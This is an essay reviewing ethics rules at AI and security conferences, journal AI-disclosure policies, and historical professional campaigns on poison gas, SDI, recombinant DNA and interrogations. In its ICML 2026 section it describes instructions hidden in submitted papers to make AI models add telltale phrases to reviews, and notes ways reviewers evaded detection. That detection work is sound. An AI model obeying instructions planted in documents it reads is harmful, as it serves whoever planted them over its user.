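In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to discuss its possible consequences for society, good and bad. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Half were no longer than 138 words, and the average was 169. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

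About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which NeurIPS allowed when authors could foresee no particular application. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. By this measure, authors whose work was closest to practical use engaged the most.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 broader impact statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and found that some described only benefits. Others named a field where people might use the work but did not explain how it would affect anyone. Some authors took the task seriously, including one team that worked through the consequences for parole decisions.

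Authors had little incentive to write more. NeurIPS told them that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but that it could reject papers on ethical grounds. An author who described a serious danger might therefore only attract unwelcome attention. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers by Abuhamad and Rheault. Most respondents had spent less than two hours on their statement, and respondents tended to see it as a burden.

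A separate ethics review had more direct consequences for a few papers. Reviewers could flag any submission, and the conference sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on the condition that their authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). At most seven papers therefore had data removed, which changes the research as well as the text.

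In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with a question on a new checklist about whether the paper discussed potential negative effects on society. Its chairs said authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed these issues. Ashurst and colleagues caution that one year, with few examples for authors to follow, was too short to judge what impact statements could achieve.

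Checklists can be just as perfunctory. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied the checklists of 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a leading NLP conference, which made the checklists public. Authors answered "yes" more often to questions about their experiments than to questions about risks.

Jinnath and Zhao conclude that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. This is too harsh, because authors were asked whether their paper discussed any risks, and they can answer "no" without believing that the work has none. Jinnath and Zhao also call about 45% of the explanations for "no" answers inadequate because they were blank or had at most ten words, but ten words are sometimes enough. Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness. For 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers, authors said that a topic did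 not apply and then answered "yes" to a follow-up question about it.

### Ethics in security papers

Computer security research can harm people before anyone publishes it. In one well-known case, researchers tested, without the developers' consent, whether they could get flawed code into Linux, the open-source operating system. A university ethics board decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it after an outcry. Security conferences then set up their own ethics committees and expanded their guidance.

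Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, checked all 1,154 papers from the four top security conferences of 2024. The conferences recommended discussing ethics where relevant but did not require it, and 839 papers (73%) did not discuss it. Many of those 839 were proofs or system designs, whose authors may have seen nothing to discuss. Among the 116 papers that involved human participants, 102 discussed ethics. Medical research has had formal rules on human participants since the 1970s, and university boards now enforce similar ones, so the conferences' recommendation can't be the only reason for that high rate.

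Only figures from more than one year can show whether authors wrote more about ethics after conferences asked them to. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite a study by a different Zhang and colleagues, which found that such discussion had increased at major security conferences over several years. The new guidance may have contributed to the increase, but the Linux case had also made researchers more aware of ethics.

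In 2025 USENIX Security, one of the four conferences, made discussion of ethics compulsory. Researchers could measure the effect by counting specific decisions, such as leaving out sensitive data, and comparing the change with any change at conferences without the requirement. This count would still miss studies that researchers abandoned for ethical reasons, because those studies produce no paper.

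### Do authors change the research or only the paper?

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in the research itself. The team studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. ICLR publishes rejected papers and their reviews, so the team could compare a flagged paper with the version its authors later submitted elsewhere or posted online. They found 446 such pairs.

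| What changed in response to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In some of the 76 papers with real changes, authors had removed identifying details from data, obtained consent or added safety tests. The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

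The 17% is a rough guide to the effect of ethics flags. It may be too high, because authors could have changed their methods for other reasons. It may also be too low, because the 446 papers are only about a quarter of the 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew, and authors may have abandoned some of the others because of the flag. The study also leaves out about 640 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, where reviewers had the most leverage.

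In most of the 25 histories, only one of three to five reviewers had flagged the concern, and ignoring one reviewer's opinion is not always wrong. It would help to know how often authors change their methods after a technical criticism. If they rarely do that either, the problem is peer review in general rather than a lack of interest in ethics.

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about ethics flags from earlier submissions. This would remove the advantage of resubmitting a paper to reviewers who might not notice the problem. They also suggest reviewing ethics before researchers collect data. This timing would be much better because most of the work is done by submission, but reviewing every project early would be a lot of work for conferences that receive over 20,000 papers.

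Conferences and journals can regulate a research choice more directly when it is visible in the paper. For about fifty years, engineers tested image-processing software on a photograph of the Swedish model Lena Forsén. It was a crop of a 1972 Playboy centrefold that a team at the University of Southern California scanned in early 1973, according to Digital Camera World's *The patron saint of JPEG has been cancelled* (2024). IEEE stopped allowing the image in new manuscripts on 1 April 2024, according to 404 Media's *Scientific Journal Bans Images of 'Lena,' Researchers' Favorite Centerfold*.

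This rule should be easy to enforce, because an editor can recognise the picture at a glance and an author can use another one. But nobody appears to have published counts of how often the picture was used before and after the ban, so it is unclear whether IEEE ended a common practice or banned one that most engineers had already given up.

### The AI ban at ICML 2026

Reviewing is much harder to regulate because reviewers work in private. In 2025 ICML banned them from using large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its organisers then surveyed past reviewers and found them divided. In the second of two surveys, which had 74 responses, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*).

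For 2026, ICML therefore adopted two policies on reviewers' use of AI. One banned it entirely, and the other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. ICML warned that reviewers who broke their assigned policy could have their own papers rejected. Reviewers under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy, except for 486 late recruits who had to follow it.

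ICML hid instructions in submitted papers telling AI models to include two particular phrases in any review they wrote, which exposed reviewers who carelessly copied a model's text. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the ban contained the phrases. ICML rejected 497 papers tied to 398 of these reviewers, and the other 108 were not reviewing on behalf of a paper still under consideration. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

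The organisers describe the 795 reviews as about 1% of the total, which includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. The 795 are 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. This figure is a minimum, because reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the text or removing the instructions, and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

Kim and colleagues, who include several of the conference's organisers, also measured AI use by surveying reviewers anonymously and by running some of the reviews through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

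| Sign of AI use | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written, among randomly assigned reviewers | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The first two rows don't isolate the ban's effect, because reviewers who disliked AI were more likely to choose the ban. The third row avoids this problem because Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. All of these reviewers would accept either policy, and their papers all allowed AI. In samples of 500 reviews from each group, the ban reduced the share with apparent AI text by about 13 percentage points.

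This is much better evidence than most studies of professional rules provide, because it combines random assignment with observations of real conduct. Pangram makes mistakes, so neither percentage is reliable by itself, but the errors probably affected both groups similarly. The result applies to reviewers who were willing to work without AI, and a ban might have less effect on those who were not.

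The ban was still far from fully effective. Pangram judged about half of the reviews under it to be at least partly AI-written, and more than a fifth of surveyed reviewers admitted breaking it. The true share could be higher, because the survey left out reviewers ICML had caught, and those with awards for good work were more likely to answer. Common explanations for breaking the ban included heavy workloads and uncertainty about what was acceptable. But 62% of reviewers who had not used AI gave the policy as a reason, which also suggests that the rule mattered.

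The choice of policy barely changed ICML's acceptance rate. Among papers whose authors allowed AI in reviewing, ICML accepted 27.0% of those the researchers randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of the rest. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

None of this measures deterrence. Everyone under the ban faced the same possible penalty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the rule. It also ended before anyone could see how the 497 rejections would affect later conduct. If ICML catches fewer reviewers next year, reviewers may be using AI less, or they may have learned to remove the hidden instructions.

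The penalties were also uneven. Rejecting a reviewer's paper also punished the co-authors, who may have known nothing about the review, while reviewers who disguised their AI use went unpunished. Some survey respondents argued that unenforceable rules mainly punish honest people. They wanted conferences to hold reviewers responsible for the quality of their reviews, whatever tools they use.

### Disclosure rules at ICLR and in journals

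ICLR came closer to that approach in 2026. It allowed authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the results. ICLR said it would reject papers for extensive undisclosed use of AI, and could reject reviewers' own papers if they posted reviews with false claims or invented references. It used software to find suspicious cases, but promised to act only if a person found concrete evidence.

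This protects people from false accusations based on the software's output, but it also leaves little risk for a careful author who hides AI use, because a well-checked paper may contain no evidence of how the author wrote it. Invented references are strong evidence only of carelessness. ICLR announced these measures before it had finished enforcing them and gave no total for rejections, so its results cannot be compared with ICML's.

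Journals have relied on disclosure even more. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals from all fields. About 70% had a policy on AI writing in January 2025, with 3,556 requiring authors to disclose AI use and only 27 banning it. The study also estimated that, across 5.2 million papers from 2021 to mid-2025, the amount of AI-written text grew at about the same rate in journals with and without policies.

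The similar growth rates are weak evidence that the policies failed. Nearly all the journals that required disclosure allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing, so reducing use was not the main aim. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some of the papers they counted under a policy probably appeared before it existed.

The disclosure figures are more worrying for the journals. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, only 76 disclosed AI writing help in the methods or acknowledgments. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, but they estimated that by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Some authors may have disclosed AI use elsewhere, such as in a cover letter, or thought that minor editing did not count.

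Two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with AI policies, but about 70% of all the journals had policies, so authors may have been no more likely to disclose AI use where there was one. A proper comparison would need the number of papers in each group, not just the number of journals. Authors may also fear that editors and reviewers will think less of a paper if they disclose AI use. An editor can check whether a clinical trial was registered but may be unable to tell a paper that hides AI use from one that follows the rule.

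## Weapons and gene splicing: physicists, chemists and biologists

Conferences and journals set rules for their own authors, but professional bodies have also tried to influence governments. Tracing that influence requires establishing what was already under way before a body issued its statement, whether decision-makers used the statement, and what else could explain the outcome.

Chemists in the 1920s, biologists in the 1970s and physicists in the 1980s all took public positions on dangerous uses of their science. The chemists probably had the most influence on a national government, and they used it to delay a ban on chemical weapons.

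### The chemists who opposed a ban on poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Countries could still develop, make and stockpile them, and the protocol provided for no inspections or penalties. Several governments joined on the condition that they could stop observing the ban if an enemy broke it, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026).

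American diplomats had helped bring about the protocol, and President Calvin Coolidge supported it. But in August 1925, less than two months after the signing, the American Chemical Society (ACS) passed a resolution against ratification at a meeting of more than a thousand members in Los Angeles. The chemists argued that a ban would hamper research for national defence and bring back older and crueller ways of fighting.

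According to a reference article from EBSCO, opponents of the protocol often pointed out that 25% of soldiers hit by artillery shells had died, compared with 3% of gas casualties. This was a poor argument for gas because the figures leave out lasting injuries, which doctors then knew little about, and because armies might use gas in addition to shells, as they had in World War I.

The argument about defence was better. The protocol allowed the United States to keep making gas, but Congress might well have been less willing to pay for a weapon that the country had promised not to use first.

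The ACS was not a neutral adviser, because it had close ties to the army's Chemical Warfare Service, which historians such as Daniel Jones and Hugh Slotten have documented. At least 500 ACS members had served in the service during the war, and it was struggling to survive in peacetime. According to the History News Network, the service's head, General Amos Fries, and other chemical warfare experts ran a publicity campaign to persuade Americans that gas was humane. Veterans' groups also joined the opposition. *Poison Gas*, a newspaper report from November 1926, describes members of the American Legion appealing to Coolidge to withdraw his support.

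The ACS lobbied every senator. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg met its representatives that November but could not reach a compromise. When the Senate debated the protocol in December, one of the senators who called for its rejection argued the society's case. The administration saw that it could not get the required two-thirds majority and withdrew the protocol without a vote.

Four years earlier, the Senate had approved a treaty with a similar ban on gas by 72 votes to none, though it never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. Senators had voted within seven weeks of the signing, which gave opponents little time to organise, but the ACS and its allies had about 18 months to campaign against the Geneva Protocol. The change in the Senate, the lobbying and the speeches are fairly strong evidence that the campaign mattered.

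The chemists' influence is harder to separate from that of the veterans, who might have defeated the protocol without them. The administration also managed the debate badly. It did not ask the War Department and the Navy to support the protocol, although both were inclined to favour it, and Coolidge did not mention it in his annual message to Congress that month. Still, only the chemists could give scientific authority to the claim that gas was humane. They also had an easier task than the protocol's supporters, since just over a third of senators can block a treaty.

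### The society changes its mind

The United States did not ratify the protocol until January 1975, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Geneva Protocol*. By then the ACS was in favour, but it had followed the government in this. Price (1974), a former president of the society, wrote to Senator Jacob Javits that the ACS had reversed its position in 1970 to support a proposal by President Richard Nixon.

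In 1973 the ACS asked for ratification without Nixon's exceptions for tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam. But the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee had asked Nixon in 1971 to reconsider these exceptions, so again the chemists were not the first to act.

In December 1974 Gerald Ford's new administration offered a compromise. It kept Nixon's legal interpretation but, as a matter of policy, gave up most first use of tear gas and herbicides in war. The American Chemical Society (1974) praised the proposal in a letter to the committee's chairman the day after the hearing, and the Senate approved the protocol within a week. The society's support probably helped, if only because it removed an old opponent, but the compromise more likely came from the senators' own objections.

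The ACS later supported the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 to 26. The chemical industry also wanted ratification, partly because the convention restricts trade with countries that do not join, so the vote is weak evidence of the society's influence.

The half-century delay had less effect on the battlefield than one might expect. The United States did not use lethal gas in World War II, even though it had not ratified the protocol. A professional society can change a government's decision on a treaty but have little effect on which weapons its army uses.

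### The pledge to refuse Star Wars money

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to develop a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the physicists' boycott, points out that SDI was a research and development programme rather than a working weapons system. Scientists who refused its money therefore seemed to be withholding work it needed.

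In spring 1985 the SDI office began recruiting university researchers. It soon had about 3,000 inquiries and described the academic response as overwhelming. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to a text reproduced by the American Physical Society. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that Congress would see every funding application as a scientific endorsement, whatever disclaimers came with it.

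The pledge spread quickly. By October 1985 it had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. That October the organisers counted nearly 60% of the physics faculty at 20 leading universities as signatories, according to a newspaper article quoted alongside UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985), a similar protest by computer scientists.

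Scientists at industrial and government laboratories chose a weaker text, *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which asked legislators to limit SDI but did not commit signers to refusing its money. Physics Today explained that laboratory staff seldom control who funds their work, so for some of them a pledge would have meant promising to resign. The sponsors included the computer scientists John Backus and Ken Thompson.

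Mathematicians involved their professional society directly. Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that about 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted on a set of resolutions, and 57% of voters backed one that said the society would lend no support to SDI. The resolution covered only people acting on the society's behalf, so individual mathematicians could still take SDI funding.

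### Did most physicists agree?

The pledge asked for more than most physicists seem to have wanted. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society (APS). Respondents considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%, but they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%.

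The physicist William Shurcliff got a far more lopsided result when he wrote to all 1,505 American residents in the National Academy of Sciences directory. Of the 530 who replied, 461 opposed SDI and 20 supported it. Shurcliff had told recipients that the programme was doomed and that the results would go to Congress, which probably discouraged supporters from answering. Even if no non-respondent opposed SDI, the 461 opponents would be 31% of those he wrote to.

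The signers also hoped to persuade the public. In January 1985, before the pledge, 62% of Americans in a newspaper and television poll thought such a defence could work and 23% thought it could not. By November the figures were 58% and 27%. The pledge may have contributed, but a four-point change could easily be due to chance or other news.

### Applicants and budgets

There appears to be no study of whether the signers kept their promise. Even if all of them did, the problem of replacement remained, because the SDI office could hire others. An SDI official, Simon Worden, told Physics Today that very little of the work was basic research and that only a small percentage of people in technical and engineering fields had signed. The office had an interest in playing down the boycott, but it could indeed turn to companies and weapons laboratories. Not all of the 3,000 early inquiries were serious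 applications, but they suggest that the office could also find willing academics.

Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in 1985 that the department should not fund even basic research by people who publicly rejected its aims. Under such a policy, physicists who signed a public refusal would have risked the other military grants they relied on.

Congress kept increasing SDI's budget after the pledge began, though by less than the administration wanted. It had approved almost $1.4 billion for fiscal 1985 (*Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*, Los Angeles Times, 1985). It approved $3.5 billion of the $4.8 billion requested for 1987 (*The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, The Scientist) and $3.9 billion of the $5.8 billion requested for 1988 (*Star Wars Hollow Promise*, Time).

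Congress probably would have made many of the cuts even without the physicists. In April 1985, about two months before the Cornell petition began to circulate, opponents in Congress were already planning to attack the next year's budget request. They argued that the federal deficit was too large and that the SDI office had spent only 2.5% of its current budget five months into the year.

The requests were also unrealistic, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Between 1985 and 1993, Congress gave the SDI office an average of 29% less than it requested, and every cut was at least 20%. The gap between the administration's requests and the funding it received is therefore weak evidence of the pledge's effect, because an agency that expects cuts has a reason to ask for more.

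Later funding gives even less support to the idea that scientists' opposition restrained the programme. Congress approved $4.15 billion for 1992, the most up to then. The Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' Program Blooms as Cold War Fades* (1991) attributes the change to a smaller and cheaper plan and to the Gulf War, when television viewers thought they saw Patriot missiles destroying Iraqi Scuds. Several leading Democrats who had opposed SDI came to support a limited defence.

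The pledge made it harder for officials to present scientists as united behind SDI, which was one of its purposes. Worden said the office had noticed the signatures and the signers' strong feelings. But nobody has shown that the pledge changed a particular vote in Congress.

### The American Physical Society's study of laser weapons

The APS had taken a different approach in November 1983, well before the pledge, when its governing council authorised a technical study of directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams that might destroy missiles in flight. The Pentagon encouraged the study and gave the group access to secret information. To stay independent, the APS paid for the study with its own money and $200,000 each from the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation.

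The group included scientists from military and weapons laboratories as well as universities. In *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and their colleagues concluded that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. One type, the excimer laser, needed pulses with about 10,000 times as much energy. They estimated that even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to make an informed decision about whether such weapons would work.

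The group did not conclude that missile defence was impossible. It left out costs, software, arms control and kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it. This restraint made the study harder to dismiss than a petition, but limited how much Congress could learn from it about SDI as a whole.

In exchange for access to secret information, the group had to let the SDI office review its text before publication. The group submitted what it thought was an unclassified report in September 1986, and in December the office objected to about half of it. After months of revision, the physicists received a version so heavily cut that they refused it. They negotiated to restore some of the material, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, and the APS released the study in April 1987.

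Some of the physicists suspected that the Pentagon was holding the study back while Congress decided on SDI's funding, according to *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*. If they were right, officials expected the study to influence the budget. But the study's length and the number of offices that had to clear it could also explain the delay.

The review introduced an error into the summary. The group had given the correct power for chemical lasers, but the SDI office made it use a lower figure. The office later allowed the physicists to write that these lasers had exceeded one megawatt, and they corrected the chapter but forgot the summary. The summary therefore still said that chemical lasers needed to be 100 times as powerful, although the published power implied a factor of about 20 (Physics Today, 1987).

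Supporters of SDI attacked the study at once. Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, complained that it drew conclusions about SDI as a whole from directed-energy weapons alone. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, found the mistake about chemical lasers and disputed other calculations. Fifty-one members of Congress asked Canavan to answer the group's reply, according to Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, which suggests they expected the report to be used.

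The APS council drew further criticism by issuing its own statement about early deployment. Lowell Wood, a weapons scientist, objected that the council had done no technical study of the question. The objection was fair, since early deployment would have relied on kinetic weapons, which the study group had not examined.

### Was the study responsible for the decline in laser funding?

A second GAO report, also called *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), shows that annual funding for directed-energy weapons fell by about 80%, from a peak of $827 million in fiscal year 1988 to $162 million by 1993. At first sight, this suggests that the study was very influential.

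But funding for laser weapons peaked in the first budget that Congress passed after the study. If the physicists had turned Congress against these weapons, funding should have started to fall that year, although it might have risen even more without the study. Both houses were also already determined to cut at least $2 billion from the overall SDI request.

The Pentagon had also begun to turn towards kinetic weapons before the study appeared. According to GAO, the Defense Secretary and senior advisers worked out a first system based on them in autumn 1986, and Reagan approved the outline in December. The SDI office received the physicists' draft that September, so officials could have known its conclusions before they made the change. But there is no sign that the draft prompted the change, and the office already had its own information about the lasers' progress.

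Other causes explain much of the later decline. GAO reports that directed-energy work lost priority after the Soviet Union collapsed and President George H. W. Bush decided in 1991 to prepare for smaller attacks. In 1992 Congress told the Pentagon to move long-term research out of the SDI office. These events came too late to explain the first cuts. In 1989 the office ended contracts for a ground-based laser for lack of money, and it dropped the excimer laser partly because of technical problems. The study might have contributed to these decisions, but GAO's account doesn't link them to it.

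The physicists' forecast held up well. In 1993 the SDI office estimated that it needed another four years and $777 million before it could decide whether to fund full demonstrations of its main directed-energy systems. The decision would then have come ten years after the physicists' study, and the office was requesting too little money to meet even that schedule. Budget cuts caused some of the delay, so it is an imperfect test of the forecast, but the forecast was clearly more accurate than the office's original plan to be ready by about 1990.

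### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that this recombinant DNA could create bacteria that spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours.

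Berg's group asked for a temporary halt. They also proposed an international meeting for early 1975 and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee to write safety rules.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California that February. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that a few experiments would still have to wait. Some experiments would require specially equipped laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside the lab.

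The biologists' influence on government is unusually easy to trace. NIH set up the committee in October 1974, three months after Berg's group asked for it. The committee met the day after Asilomar ended and adopted the meeting's recommendations as temporary rules. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, and researchers it funded had to follow them. No other group was pressing NIH for such rules before the biologists raised the issue, so it is hard to see what else could have produced them so quickly.

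The effect on what researchers did is less certain. No breach of the pause is known, but it lasted only about seven months, and some of the experiments might not have happened in that time anyway. Berg had already postponed a plan to insert DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria after another biologist objected in 1971, so at least one important experiment had stopped before the letter was written.

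### Why the pause held

Few laboratories could do this work in 1974. Many of the people who ran them knew each other, and they depended on each other for materials. Stanley Cohen, another Stanford scientist who signed the letter, controlled an important piece of carrier DNA and asked anyone who wanted it to promise not to use it for certain risky experiments. A biologist who ignored the pause would have risked losing the cooperation of colleagues.

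Waiting was also fairly easy. Researchers could do other experiments in the meantime, and they knew when the meeting would take place. If everyone waited, nobody would lose a race to publish. This comes close to Bicchieri's conditions for a norm, since each laboratory could expect the others to wait and to disapprove if it went ahead.

Compliance became harder once there were detailed rules and valuable discoveries to make. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to copy the rat insulin gene, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. This case shows that researchers in a field can respect a short pause and still struggle to follow permanent rules, although one case does not show that breaches were common.

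The most serious criticism of Asilomar is that its organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the main agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents. The historian Susan Wright has argued that this turned a broad social question into a technical one, which scientists could settle among themselves. In the organisers' defence, the meeting lasted only four days and might have produced no agreement on a wider agenda. But because its scope was so narrow, Asilomar is poor evidence that scientists can restrain work that a government or an industry wants.

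The accidents that worried Berg's group did not happen, and NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s as biologists learned more about the risks. The pause may therefore have prevented no harm, but it was still a sensible precaution because the risks were unknown at the time and the delay was short.

### Who had to agree, and what governments wanted

| Statement | Who had to go along with it | Could others replace those who refused? | What the government wanted |
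|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists' resolution, 1925 | Just over a third of senators | Nobody was refusing work | The president wanted ratification, and the Chemical Warfare Service did not |
| Biologists' letter, 1974 | A small number of laboratories | Not easily within a few months | NIH was ready to write rules |
| Physicists' pledge, 1985 | Thousands of researchers in universities, companies and laboratories | Yes | The president wanted the programme |

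The physicists had far more signatures than the biologists, but the biologists didn't need as many because eleven well-known scientists could reach most of the laboratories that mattered. Even though the physicists recruited majorities in many leading departments, the SDI office still had plenty of engineers to hire.

Physicists also had to keep refusing for as long as the programme lasted, whereas the biologists knew their pause would soon end or be replaced by official rules. NIH took over enforcement, and no government agency was going to do the same for the physicists.

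These differences all favour the same outcome, so three cases cannot show which of them mattered most. Government interest could well be the most important, because it also affects the others. A government that badly wants a technology can pay for replacements for scientists who refuse to work on it, and keep the work secret from colleagues who would disapprove. At about the time of Berg's letter, the Soviet Union began a secret programme to use the new genetic techniques in biological weapons.

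## Bodies that can withhold certification, funding or recognition

When physicists turned down missile-defence money, the Strategic Defense Initiative office could hire other people. People who refuse are harder to replace when everyone qualified for the work needs something from a body that opposes it. American psychologists need a licence to practise, many hospitals want their anaesthesiologists to hold board certification, and Chinese computer scientists need funders and employers to give them credit for their papers.

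### Psychologists at Guantánamo

After the September 2001 attacks, psychologists advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, the US military prison in Cuba. Two psychologists working as contractors designed the CIA's interrogation programme, which included waterboarding. In 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA), the main American society for the profession, appointed a task force to decide what its ethics code allowed. The task force said that psychologists must not take part in torture or cruel treatment but could ethically advise on interrogations for national security. Most of its voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies.

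The American Psychiatric Association, whose members are medical doctors, took a stricter position. In May 2006 it said they should not participate directly in interrogations, and the Pentagon soon announced that it would try to use psychologists instead. The statement seems to have changed which profession did the work, but probably not how much of it was done.

Members of the APA who opposed its policy forced a vote in 2008 on a resolution against working at sites that held people in violation of international law or the US Constitution. The resolution passed by 8,792 votes to 6,157. It made exceptions for psychologists who worked for the detainees or for an independent human rights group. It became APA policy but not an enforceable part of the ethics code, and psychologists went on working at Guantánamo.

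The APA was also reluctant to use the powers it had. At the end of 2013 it closed, without charges, a complaint against a psychologist who had advised interrogators at Guantánamo in 2002. It had no power over the CIA's two contractors, because neither was a member by the time details of their work became public. Like ACM, the APA can expel members but cannot stop anyone from practising. State boards license psychologists, although many use the APA's ethics code.

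In 2014 the journalist James Risen published a book alleging that the APA had worked with the government to support its interrogation programme. The APA hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His July 2015 report concluded that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the 2005 guidelines from restricting the department more than its own rules already did.

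A month later the APA's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national-security interrogations. By the end of the year the US military had withdrawn psychologists from a wide range of work with detainees at Guantánamo, citing the new APA policy. In January 2016 the Pentagon asked the APA to reconsider, which suggests the policy had made a difference.

This is fairly strong evidence that a professional society changed what a government agency did. The withdrawal came within five months, the military attributed it to the ban, and no other event that autumn would explain why psychologists in particular had to leave. The threat of punishment was indirect, however, because the 2015 ban, like the 2008 resolution, was not one of the enforceable standards in the ethics code. A military psychologist who ignored it might have faced a complaint to a state licensing board, but it was uncertain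 how the board would respond.

The Pentagon also had much less to lose by 2015. President Obama had restricted interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual in January 2009, and only about a hundred detainees remained at Guantánamo. The ban therefore came too late to stop the abuses that had led to it. It also removed military psychologists who were treating detainees, and supporters of those psychologists argued that this harmed the people the APA wanted to protect. If the APA had issued the same ban in 2005, the Pentagon might have resisted much harder or relied on staff from other professions.

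Former APA officials and military psychologists dispute Hoffman's report. Five people criticised in it sued the APA, Hoffman and his law firm for defamation in 2017. Critics of the report argue that the Defense Department had already adopted policies against abuse by 2005, and that the APA's guidelines were consistent with those policies and did not provide cover for mistreatment. If they are right, the APA's cooperation with the department was less sinister than Hoffman concluded.

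The dispute matters much more for judging the officials' motives than for judging the ban's effect. The council voted because it believed the report, and the military withdrew the psychologists because of the vote. Both steps would have happened even if Hoffman had misread some of the evidence.

### Doctors and executions

The American Medical Association (AMA) has opposed doctors' participation in executions since 1980. Its code of ethics bars doctors from prescribing or injecting the drugs, choosing the injection site, monitoring the prisoner's vital signs or giving technical advice. Doctors may certify a death after someone else has declared it. The AMA can expel a member who breaks these rules, but most American doctors are not members.

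In a survey published in 2001, Farber and colleagues found that very few practising doctors knew of any guidelines on taking part in executions, and that a large minority were willing to do at least one thing the AMA prohibited. The survey measured willingness, not conduct, and hardly any doctor is ever asked to help with an execution. But a state that needs one or two doctors can find them even if only a tiny share of the profession is willing.

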